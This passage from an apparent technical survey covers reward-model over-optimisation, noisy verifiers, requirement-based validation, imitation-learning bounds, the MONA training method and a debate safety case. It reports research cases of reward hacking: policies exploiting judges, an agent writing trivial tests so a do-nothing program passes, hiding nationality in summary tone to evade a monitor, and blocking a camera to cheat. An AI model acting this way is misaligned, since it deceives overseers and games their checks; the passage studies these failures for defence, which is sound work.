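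Reinforcement learning has no fixed n, so developers usually penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give the usual objective as

average score − λ × KL(new policy ‖ initial policy)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far the policy has moved. For each response, take the natural logarithm of how many times more probable it has become, then average over the new policy's responses. The unit is the nat. Best-of-100 sampling comes to about 3.6 nats. A policy that produced only the bad responses in the example, in their original proportions, would make each of them 100 times as probable, which is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. A limit on the divergence has to be below 4.6 nats to rule out that policy, and the same limit restricts how much the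 policy can improve.

### Scaling laws for over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how the damage grows. Human labels would have cost too much, so they had a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters label 100,000 pairs of responses instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

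The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the change in the gold score:

- best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constant α describes the initial improvement and β the later loss, and both depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would be at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 candidates per prompt. Gao and his co-authors chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

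Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold score to responses unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may continue to reward length beyond the point where it helps. They draw this conclusion because random noise in the proxy does not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise of the same variance, and the gold score and the noise are both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects equally for quality and for noise, so the gold score rises by half as much as the proxy score, and more optimisation never lowers it.

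Larger reward models and more data gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Larger policies gained less from optimisation, and their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence as those of smaller policies. In these experiments the KL penalty worked like early stopping, since it did not improve the gold score at any given divergence.

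Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and fit a new reward model to them. Under simplifying assumptions, dividing the same total distance d into k rounds adds βd ln k to the gold score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from ten to twenty. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

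Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods' results, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in performance.

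In these experiments, the gold model is correct by definition. Real annotators can prefer a response that only looks good, and the curves do not include this second source of error.

### How far a given number of comparisons can take a policy

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the true rewards of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain is at most

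σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The two terms in the minimum have a similar explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about any others, so the best possible result is to find the best of those 2M. The best of n normal draws improves very slowly as n grows, roughly as the square root of log n. Limiting the divergence to K has much the same effect as letting the policy choose among only about e^K samples.

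If every response is relevant (p = 1), increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. The formula also implies that K should grow with the logarithm of M, so ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 more nats of optimisation. Optimising further leaves the ceiling unchanged and may make a real policy worse.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the highest gold score each proxy could reach. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99% of the variation in this peak, compared with 57% for M itself. But ln M without the square root fit just as well, and the predicted form was clearly better only for the larger proxies. The pattern held, with a slightly looser fit, when random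 noise changed a third of the labels. Aouad and colleagues did not use human preferences, and they selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy.

### More accurate reward models and better policies

Developers usually compare reward models by accuracy, the share of pairs they rank correctly. For best-of-n sampling, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, because the method uses only the ranking. In reinforcement learning, the size of the differences between rewards matters too.

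Suppose three responses, from best to worst, are A, B and C. One reward model scores them 0.502, 0.501 and 0.500. The order is correct, but the policy learns almost nothing from such small differences. Another scores them 1, 0 and 0.1, which swaps B and C but quickly moves the policy towards A. Multiplying all the scores by a constant does not always help, because the large differences may be only among responses that the policy almost never produces.

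Razin and colleagues define *reward variance* as the spread of scores over the policy's own responses. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of this variance. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time ten times as long, however accurate the reward model is. The variance also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor one for another.

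In their main experiment, the policy was a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and an existing reward model supplied the true rewards. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from a public dataset. They made a sixth, with perfect accuracy, by compressing the differences between the true rewards. The table compares three of the six.

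| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on the dataset's responses | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes through the training prompts, one proxy worked better than the true rewards. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. A measure that averaged variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

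The negative correlation partly reflects the inclusion of the artificial reward model, and Razin and colleagues do not conclude that accuracy is harmful. With longer training, the gains from the proxies levelled off sooner and could reverse. Policies trained with accurate reward models also tended to reach a given true reward with less KL divergence. Accuracy therefore matters more when developers optimise for longer.

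Other evidence also suggests that a reward model's benchmark accuracy is a weak guide to the quality of the policy trained with it. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), the accuracy of eight strong reward models ranged from 55.5% to 68.5%, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The least accurate reward model produced the highest-scoring policy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls this discrepancy the "proxy gap" and aims to reduce it with a benchmark that better predicts policy quality.

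*R-Align* (2026) examines reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. Verdict accuracy alone predicted policy quality poorly, but a score that also checked the reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with policy quality on one benchmark. A correct verdict given for the wrong reason still counts as correct on a fixed set of pairs, but the faulty reason may lead to mistakes once the policy changes.

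### Learning from weak or noisy rewards

For mathematics and code, developers often replace the reward model with a *verifier*, which marks each response right or wrong. It may compare the answer with a key, run tests on a program or use another model as a judge. The policy produces several responses to each prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

A verifier can make many mistakes and still be useful. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) measures its quality by

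J = share of correct responses accepted − share of wrong responses accepted

If a verifier accepts 80% of correct responses and 30% of wrong ones, J is 0.5. Correct responses still get more reward on average, but the difference is half what it would be with a perfect verifier, so learning is slower. If J is 0, the policy learns nothing, and if J is negative, it learns to give wrong responses.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this on short Python exercises. They trained a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters and, with a set probability (the noise level), reversed all the test results for a group of responses. The model trained without noise scored about 0.89 on average on new exercises. The score fell by less than one percentage point with 20% noise and by about two with 30%, and both drops were smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements.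 It fell substantially with 40% noise.

Plesner and colleagues drew this noise afresh each time, so the policy could not learn to exploit it. When they replaced the tests with an AI judge, the judge made errors that the policy might be able to exploit. With a 30-billion-parameter judge the best score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 for real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge the best score was 0.704, and the score then fell to 0.652 while the judge's ratings rose. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one's approvals were less reliable. The researchers ran each judge only once and did not establish how the policy got the higher ratings.

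Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the kind of error matters more than the number. Random errors mostly slow learning. Wrong approvals that the policy can learn to trigger may stop progress or destroy the policy, even if they are rare at first. In one experiment they describe, a verifier for arithmetic problems also accepted any response containing the word "python". The share of correct answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound verifier. When the word triggered approval only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

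The problem in the best-of-100 example also occurs when a policy is trained. A response that wrongly earns a reward may be too rare to affect the verifier's measured accuracy, but training makes it common. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that neither the overall error rate nor J reliably predicts how training will turn out when errors are systematic.

AI judges can fail in the same way without anyone planting an error. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of a policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which its judge tended to approve. In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses. Training the judge on known tricks prevented such collapses, but a new search found other phrases that it wrongly approved.

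*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes learning only from rejections. A failed test shows that a program is wrong, but a program that passes may still contain errors. The method avoids directly rewarding programs approved by mistake, so training no longer pushes the policy toward them.

How well a model learns from bad supervision also depends on its earlier training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph problems, with some of the correct answers replaced by each model's most common wrong answer. With up to 30% of the labels wrong, most models did nearly as well as with clean labels. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70% wrong, but Llama models did worse with 50% or more wrong, as did Qwen models on graph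 problems.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining. Llama models reached high training rewards quickly, but on mathematics their written reasoning often did not support their correct answers, which suggests memorisation. To test this explanation, the researchers trained a Llama model on more mathematical text and then fine-tuned it on worked reasoning. The model could then learn even when 70% of the labels were wrong. Fine-tuning on the same problems without the reasoning helped much less. This supports the idea from weak-to-strong research that poor labels can draw out abilities a model already has.

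Qwen's tolerance may be partly misleading, because rewards may seem to teach a model answers it had already seen. According to Gupta and Joshi, one Qwen mathematics model could reconstruct 55% of the problems in MATH-500, a popular benchmark, from the first 60% of their text, compared with 4% for a Llama model. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

Rahman and colleagues also trained models without any correct answers, rewarding them either for agreeing with the majority of their own responses or for being confident. Majority voting helped only the Qwen models that specialise in mathematics. Another Qwen model improved at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as its responses converged on a single output. Rewarding confidence led to collapse in every setting.

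### Many requirements in place of one score

All of these failures involve optimising a single measure of success. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose *Aligned-PAC learning*, which uses many measures and tests the system on some it has never encountered.

Each requirement has three parts: a loss ℓ, a distribution D of situations, and a threshold τ for the highest acceptable average loss. The requirements themselves come from a distribution T. The aim is to find a system h that minimises

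P[average of ℓ(h, x) over situations x from D > τ], for a requirement (ℓ, D, τ) drawn from T

This is the probability that the system violates a randomly chosen requirement. Ordinary PAC learning is the special case in which there is a single requirement and the objective is the average loss.

One requirement for the self-driving car might set a minimum accuracy for predicting human driving on ordinary roads. Another might cap the collision rate at 0.1% in a set of situations that all contain a hazard. A car with a 50% chance of hitting the hazard would fail this second requirement, and keeping its lane better than the first requires would not make up for that. A third requirement might be a full stop at stop signs, where imitating people would teach the wrong behaviour because many roll through.

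Developers train the system on some requirements and then draw new ones to test whether it meets those too. In the first validation theorem, the penalty for a requirement is the square of the amount by which the average loss exceeds the threshold, or zero if the loss doesn't exceed it. The *misalignment gap* is the average penalty over the whole family of requirements minus the average penalty over the training requirements. All losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1.

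To estimate this gap to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, developers draw N new requirements and N from the training set, with repetition. They test the system on k fresh examples of each, where

N = 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² and k = 1/ε, both rounded up

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, ln(4/δ) is 4.382, so N is 8 × 4.382/0.01, which rounds up to 3,506. With k = 10, the total is 2 × 3,506 × 10 = 70,120 examples. These numbers do not depend on how complicated the system is, because the test concerns one finished system.

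An estimate accurate to within 0.1 can miss a large failure. Suppose a car satisfies every training requirement but exceeds every other threshold by 0.3, for example by colliding 30 percentage points more often than allowed. If the training requirements are a negligible part of the family, its gap is 0.3², or 0.09, so an estimate of zero would be within the permitted error. Reducing ε to 0.01 would require about 350,000 new requirements and 70 million examples. A more elaborate estimator in the same work reduces the growth in examples from 1/ε³ to 1/ε², which is the best possible rate in general. A small gap also doesn't by itself show that a system meets its requirements, since a system that fails old and new requirements equally has no gap.

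A pass-or-fail test is often more practical. Suppose developers want to reject any system that exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over 10% of requirements. They can draw 60 new requirements, test 35 examples of each, and accept the system only if it passes all 60. A system they want to reject then has at most a 5% chance of being accepted. The test takes 2,100 examples. It extends the reasoning behind the forum's test of a single filter on 299 messages. But a margin of 0.1 is far too large for collisions, and a margin of 0.001 would take about 350,000 examples for each requirement.

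Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a training method that repeatedly puts more weight on the requirements a system fails. The resulting system meets all the training requirements if some system can meet them all by a margin and ordinary training reliably finds good solutions for each weighting. They do not establish how many training requirements are enough for the system to meet new ones.

### What the validation guarantees depend on

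The guarantees apply only to the family of requirements that developers sample from, so the family has to represent what people want. Suppose a tenth of what people want from the car concerns emergency vehicles, but the family includes no requirement about them. The car could fail in every such situation and still pass all 3,506 new requirements. Drawing ten times as many from the same family would not help. The theorem would still correctly describe the car's performance on the family, just as a filter can correctly predict the labels of a moderator who overlooks spelled-out telephone numbers.

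The proportions of different requirements matter too. If 95% are variations on lane-keeping, a car that fails every hazard requirement violates only 5% of the total. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could write requirements and search for missing ones, but warn that it may share blind spots with the system under test. Each loss must also measure the right thing. If people judge from camera footage whether the diamond is still in the vault, a human simulator will pass new requirements as easily as old ones.

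The second condition is that the system is fixed before the evaluation. If developers test many versions and keep one that passes, they are optimising against the test. Suppose they apply best-of-100 selection to versions of the system instead of responses, testing each of 100 unacceptable versions on a separate set of requirements. If each version has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%.

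This is easy to correct if developers finish all 100 versions before testing any of them. They can allow each unacceptable version a 0.05% chance of passing, which keeps the total risk at 5% and takes 153 requirements instead of 60. They can use the same 153 for every version. But if they look at the failures and change the system to fix them, those requirements have become training data, and the revised system needs a new set.

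## Long tasks: imitating an expert step by step

The validation guarantees require developers to draw test situations from a fixed distribution. But when an agent drives a car or repairs software, its actions partly determine the situations it faces later. Developers often train such agents by *behaviour cloning*. An expert performs the task many times, and the agent learns to predict the expert's action at each step. This is ordinary label prediction, with the situation as the input and the action as the label.

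All the labels come from situations that the expert reached. The agent's own mistakes can take it to other situations, where it has no labels to learn from and is likely to make more mistakes. Machine-learning researchers call this mismatch *covariate shift*. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives an example from the video game Super Mario Bros. The expert, a planning program, always jumped over obstacles from a distance. An agent that learned to copy it often got stuck against an obstacle because the demonstrations did not show how to get out. Recording more of the expert's games did not help.

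### The worst-case bound

Suppose a task has T steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. On average over the steps of the expert's own runs, the agent would choose a different action from the expert with probability ε. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that

agent's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T²ε

If the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, the reasoning is short:

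1. Until its first mistake, the agent is in exactly the situations the expert would be in.
2. The chance of a mistake somewhere along the expert's path is at most the sum of the chances at each step, which is Tε.
3. After a mistake the agent may never recover, which adds at most T to the cost.
4. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε × T.

With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, the bound is 10, a tenth of the largest possible cost. With 1,000 steps it is 1,000, which equals the largest possible cost, so the bound is useless.

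If mistakes are independent, the chance of an error-free run of 1,000 steps is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. An agent that loses every step from its first mistake onwards would then lose about 368 steps on average. The bound is higher because it allows for any pattern of mistakes. An agent that always gets the first step wrong but would copy the expert perfectly from then on has an error rate of only 0.1% on the expert's runs, yet it could ruin every task. Another agent with the same error rate might get every step wrong in one task out of 1,000 and complete the rest without a mistake. Accuracy per step is therefore a poor guide to how many long tasks an agent will complete.

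### Asking the expert about the agent's own situations

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy, *DAgger* (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects labels where the agent needs them:

1. The agent learns from the expert's demonstrations.
2. The agent attempts the task, and developers record the situations it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of these situations with the action they would take there.
4. Developers add the new labels to the old ones, retrain the agent on all of them and repeat the process.

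In early rounds the expert can take some of the actions, so that a weak agent still reaches useful situations.

Ross and colleagues tested this on a racing game whose track floats in space. With behaviour cloning, the kart kept falling off however many laps the expert recorded, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with about 1,000 labelled images each, it no longer fell off. The gain was smaller for handwriting recognition, where a mistake changes only one part of the next input. Accuracy per letter rose from 83.6% to 85.5%.

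If ε now measures the agent's error rate in its own situations, the extra cost is at most

uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If a mistake costs at most five steps, the bound for 1,000 steps at a 0.1% error rate is 5, compared with 1,000 before. But some mistakes are irreversible. An expert driver can steer back into the lane, but an expert programmer may not be able to restore a deleted database. In the worst case u is as large as T, and the bound is T²ε again.

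DAgger's guarantee also requires a policy that predicts the expert's actions well in the situations that arise during training, and more training rounds for longer tasks. The expert must be available throughout, which can be expensive if the expert is a person.

### How much data the worst case requires

The T²ε bound describes a policy with a given error rate. It doesn't establish how many demonstrations a learner needs or whether a better method could avoid the problem. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) notes that in Ross and Bagnell's worst-case example, behaviour cloning learns the task perfectly from a single demonstration.

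They then prove a limit for every method. If there are S possible situations and N demonstrations, some task exists on which the learner falls short of the expert by at least a constant times

S × T² / N

When a situation is missing from the data, the learner doesn't know what the expert would do or where each action would lead. In the tasks Rajaraman et al. construct, a wrong guess in such a situation ruins the rest of the run. The limit still applies if the learner can question the expert while acting, as in DAgger, because it can do so in only N runs. Behaviour cloning achieves the same rate when the expert is deterministic, so DAgger cannot improve on it in the worst case.

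The number of demonstrations must grow in proportion to T to keep the shortfall below a fixed share of the largest possible cost. A learner that knows how the environment responds to every action can do better. If the expert is also deterministic, a method by Rajaraman and colleagues has a shortfall that grows no faster than T^1.5 for a given number of demonstrations.

### Removing the dependence on length

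In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove a bound that does not contain T. They analyse behaviour cloning with the log loss, which sums −ln(probability of the expert's action) over all the steps of a demonstration. Minimising this sum is maximum likelihood estimation on complete demonstrations.

They compare the agent and the expert by the runs each would produce. If p is the probability of a run under the agent's policy and q its probability under the expert's, the squared *Hellinger distance* is

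D² = sum over all runs of (√p − √q)²

It is 0 if the two policies produce the same runs equally often, and 2 if they have no runs in common. Suppose a finite class Π contains the expert's policy, and let n be the number of demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − δ, D² is at most 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n. If the expert is deterministic, the agent's shortfall in reward is at most 4R × D², where R is the largest total reward for the task. Together these give

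shortfall ≤ 8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

With a million policies and δ = 5%, about 14,000 demonstrations keep the shortfall below 1% of R, whether the task takes ten steps or ten thousand.

The reason T disappears is easiest to see when every policy is deterministic. Each demonstration then counts as one example, and a policy gets it wrong if it departs from the expert at any step. The formula for the forum's filter applies unchanged. If there are a million policies to choose from and one is the expert's, 1,682 demonstrations are enough to find a policy that departs from the expert in at most 1% of tasks, with the same 5% risk of failure. In the other 99%, the agent does what the expert would do, so it never reaches an unfamiliar situation. Even if it loses everything in the remaining 1%, its shortfall is at most 1% of R.

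The result depends mainly on assuming realizability for a class of policies that does not grow with the length of the task. Foster and colleagues show that counting mistakes instead of using the log loss gives a similar bound when all policies are deterministic and training finds a perfect fit. The log loss matters when training falls slightly short of the best fit, because it keeps the resulting error from growing with T. Limiting the total reward to R only sets the units. If each step can earn up to 1, R equals T, and the possible shortfall grows in proportion to T but stays the same percentage of the total.

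Without realizability, the guarantee for a loss that counts mistakes again contains a term of order T²ε. If the best policy in the class errs on 0.1% of steps, it may depart from the expert in most runs of 1,000 steps. With the log loss, a bound without T is still possible if some policy in the class is close to the expert over whole runs, which is a much stronger requirement than being close at each step.

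The result is compatible with the limit Rajaraman's team proved, because they allow the expert to follow a different rule at every step. Suppose there are 20 situations with two possible actions each. If the expert uses one rule throughout, there are 2^20 possible policies, or about a million. If the rule can change at each of 1,000 steps, there are 2^20,000, and the logarithm is 1,000 times as large. The learner then needs about 1.4 million demonstrations to depart from the expert in at most 1% of tasks, compared with about 1,700 for a single rule. The table shows how the guaranteed shortfall grows with T for a given number of demonstrations.

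| Expert's policy | Total reward at most 1 | Up to 1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| One rule for all steps | no growth | T |
| A separate rule for each step | T | T² |

A language model uses the same network at every step, so it is closer to the first row. But longer tasks may require a more complex policy. Foster and colleagues trained imitators with the same architecture as the expert, so realizability held by design. In a walking simulation and an Atari game, lengthening the task from 50 to 500 steps did not make the imitator noticeably worse. When the task was to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, imitators did worse on longer sequences, and judging by the expert's weights, those sequences seemed to require a more complex policy.

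The result is also weaker for experts who sometimes act at random, because the shortfall shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, the number of demonstrations needed may grow with T², even when the expert follows the same rule at every step.

Questioning the expert during training does not improve these bounds in general, but it can help with particular tasks. Suppose an expert chooses the first action by a very complicated rule, and the second action can make up for a poor first one. Behaviour cloning has to learn the complicated rule, but with DAgger the agent can choose a poor first action and learn from the expert how to correct it.

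### Evidence from language-model agents

If mistakes were independent, cutting the error rate per step to a tenth would let an agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues that small gains in accuracy can therefore greatly increase the length of task a model can handle. But its experiments show that mistakes are not independent. Even when models had the necessary knowledge and a plan, their accuracy per step fell as the number of steps grew. They were also more likely to make a mistake when their context contained earlier ones. Larger models showed this effect too, but letting models reason before acting reduced it.

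If accuracy falls as a run gets longer, even without earlier mistakes, the share of runs with no mistakes will be lower than the estimated 37%. If accuracy falls only after a mistake, that share stays the same, but the other runs go more badly wrong.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, measured covariate shift in agents that repair software, a task that can take up to 80 turns. They converted the agents' runs into numerical representations and found that the student model drifted further from the expert model as a run went on. To correct this, they let the student start each task and have the expert take over at a random point within the first 30 turns. The student learns only from the expert's part of the run, and only if the final program passes its tests. In one run, the student failed to find the bug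 in 29 turns, and the expert then found and fixed it.

On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, this raised the success rate by 14% for a 7-billion-parameter student and by 13% for a 32-billion-parameter one, compared with training on complete expert runs. The method lacks DAgger's theoretical guarantee, but it produces finished programs that developers can test, whereas DAgger collects only the expert's next action in each situation.

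Lauffer and colleagues found that training students on their own runs that passed the tests could make them much worse. Some of these runs contained long loops, such as reading the same file in small pieces many times, and students learned to repeat these loops. The researchers therefore removed any run with three identical actions in a row or at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands.

In May 2026, Li, Qiang and colleagues tried a version closer to the original in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*. Student and teacher took turns at random, with the student acting more often as training progressed, and the teacher labelled every situation. The teacher was a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. The student with 4 billion parameters solved 27.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, and the student with 8 billion solved 29.8%.

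The best competing method, on-policy distillation, reached 23.4% and 26.2%. It also trains on situations the student reaches, so covariate shift alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Li and colleagues suggest that a weak student acting alone often fails early, so the teacher ends up labeling situations that don't lead to success. On 100 held-out tasks from the same source as the training data, the lead over distillation was only one task for the smaller student and three for the larger.

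DAgger also beat reinforcement learning, which rewards the student once per run for passing the tests. But the reinforcement-learning students trained on only 293 of the 2,338 training tasks, chosen for their moderate difficulty, so the comparison does not show that imitation is better in general.

These gains do not contradict the theorem that questioning the expert gives no general advantage. The theorem assumes realizability, meaning that the student can reproduce the expert exactly, and a model with 4 or 8 billion parameters probably cannot do that when the teacher is much larger.

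### When no expert can do the task

Every guarantee so far compares the agent with an expert. If nobody can perform the task, there are no demonstrations to learn from and the guarantees do not apply. People may still be able to judge the result. For example, they may be able to tell whether a new drug works even if they could not have designed it.

Judging only the outcome gives a learner much less information. The engineers could use each of the forum moderator's labels to test all one million filters, because they could check what every filter would have done with that message. The outcome of a run directly tests only policies that would have taken the same actions. With two options at each of 20 steps, there are about a million possible sequences of actions, and one run covers one of them.

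Developers can still test a finished agent on randomly chosen tasks, as the forum's engineers could test a single filter. This works only if supervisors can recognise failure and the agent cannot influence what they see.

Sometimes the consequences of an agent's work appear only after supervisors have labeled it. For example, a program may pass its tests today and corrupt a company's records next year. Supervisors who label the program today can only predict that damage, and if they cannot foresee it, collecting more labels will not help. Developers could wait and train on the eventual outcome instead, but this rewards the agent for any early action that makes the outcome look good, including misleading the people who will judge it.

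### Approving one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training agents on people's predictions about each step. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise

reward now + all expected later rewards

MONA replaces the later rewards with a judgment:

reward now + approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful an action will be for the rest of the task, made without seeing its results. The agent can still follow a long plan, but training encourages only steps whose value the overseer can recognize in advance.

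MONA targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent combines several steps to get a high reward for unwanted behaviour. For example, an agent might disable a sensor at one step and exploit this at the next. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the later reward makes the agent more likely to disable the sensor in future. MONA removes this effect by training each step only on its own reward and the overseer's approval. The overseer doesn't have to detect the trick, as long as disabling the sensor doesn't look useful.

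Farquhar and his co-authors at Google DeepMind tested this in three environments. In the first two, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, and both training methods used the same rewards.

**Writing tests and code.** The agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then a program that had to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. The experiment used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. After about 500 training steps, the agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning had begun to cheat. When the problem was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

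The agent summarised an invented loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's finances predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

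The MONA agent scored about 0.4, while the ordinary agent scored higher. Both had average monitor penalties below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, but the MONA agent's did not.

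In a small grid world, a simple agent had up to 50 steps to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earned 1 point for each box and lost 0.01 for each step. A camera ended the task when it saw a box go in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. Agents that optimised for rewards many steps ahead learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not. In a separate experiment, MONA training removed the trick from an agent that already used it every time.

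Approval must not depend on actual outcomes. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each summary and used the resulting score as the approval. The agent then learned to use the tone of its summaries to sway the fixed model's decisions, and nationality again affected who got a loan.

### What step-wise approval gives up

MONA can outperform the expert whose judgment it uses. If the approval for each action equals the reward the expert would go on to earn after it, an agent that always picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and approval does at least as well as the expert. If the approval is wrong by at most η, the agent falls short of the expert by at most 2ηT, which grows in proportion to the task's length, T.

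Small errors can add up over a long task. If the whole task is worth 1 point and each approval is off by up to 0.0001, the shortfall over 1,000 steps could be as much as 0.2 points. As with reward models, the limit on errors has to hold for every action the agent might choose, not just on average, because the agent will favour actions that the overseer overrates.

The main drawback is that the agent cannot learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained on their approval would have had difficulty learning it. Inaccurate approval can also make an agent incompetent. In the grid world, agents with very inaccurate approval had to optimise further ahead to complete the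 task reliably, which made cheating more likely.

MONA doesn't prevent tricks that fit within one step. The coding agent could still write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge, which may be difficult if a highly capable system can do serious harm in a single step. An agent could also find a longer trick by chance if each part happened to look good on its own. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because they considered the risks too limited to justify the loss of performance.

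## The debate safety case: a bound on the share of bad outputs

A MONA agent can only learn strategies whose value its overseer recognises. *Debate* is a proposal for helping overseers recognise more. Two AI models argue about an answer, a human judge decides who is right, and the verdict is the reward that trains both models.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and her co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) call theirs a sketch because much of the evidence does not exist yet.

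Their example is an AI agent that does research, including alignment research, inside an AI company. It is somewhat better than people at this work. Developers send a question to an offline datacentre, where the agent works on it for perhaps 12 hours and produces a paper that would take people one to two weeks. The developers then reset the datacentre. The main danger in this example is sabotage, such as a paper with false results. The example excludes questions that depend on value judgments.

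### How a debate reaches a verdict

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has written a large change to a program. A second model claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model defends the function by tracing it step by step, and the second disputes a step that uses a software library. They end up disagreeing over which version of the library the company runs. A person can check that quickly without understanding the rest of the program.

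The judge sees only one path through a tree of possible arguments. If every claim rests on ten smaller ones and the argument goes six levels deep, the full tree ends in a million claims, and the debate reaches only one of them. Buhl and colleagues assume that judging the whole tree would give mostly true answers. They hope debate gives the same answers with far less work, because good debaters anticipate which branches they would lose. In their sketch, a model that simulates human judges gives the verdicts.

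### Four claims and their assumptions

| Claim | Main assumption |
|---|---|
| Training has brought both debaters close to their best play. | The models did not hold back during training. |
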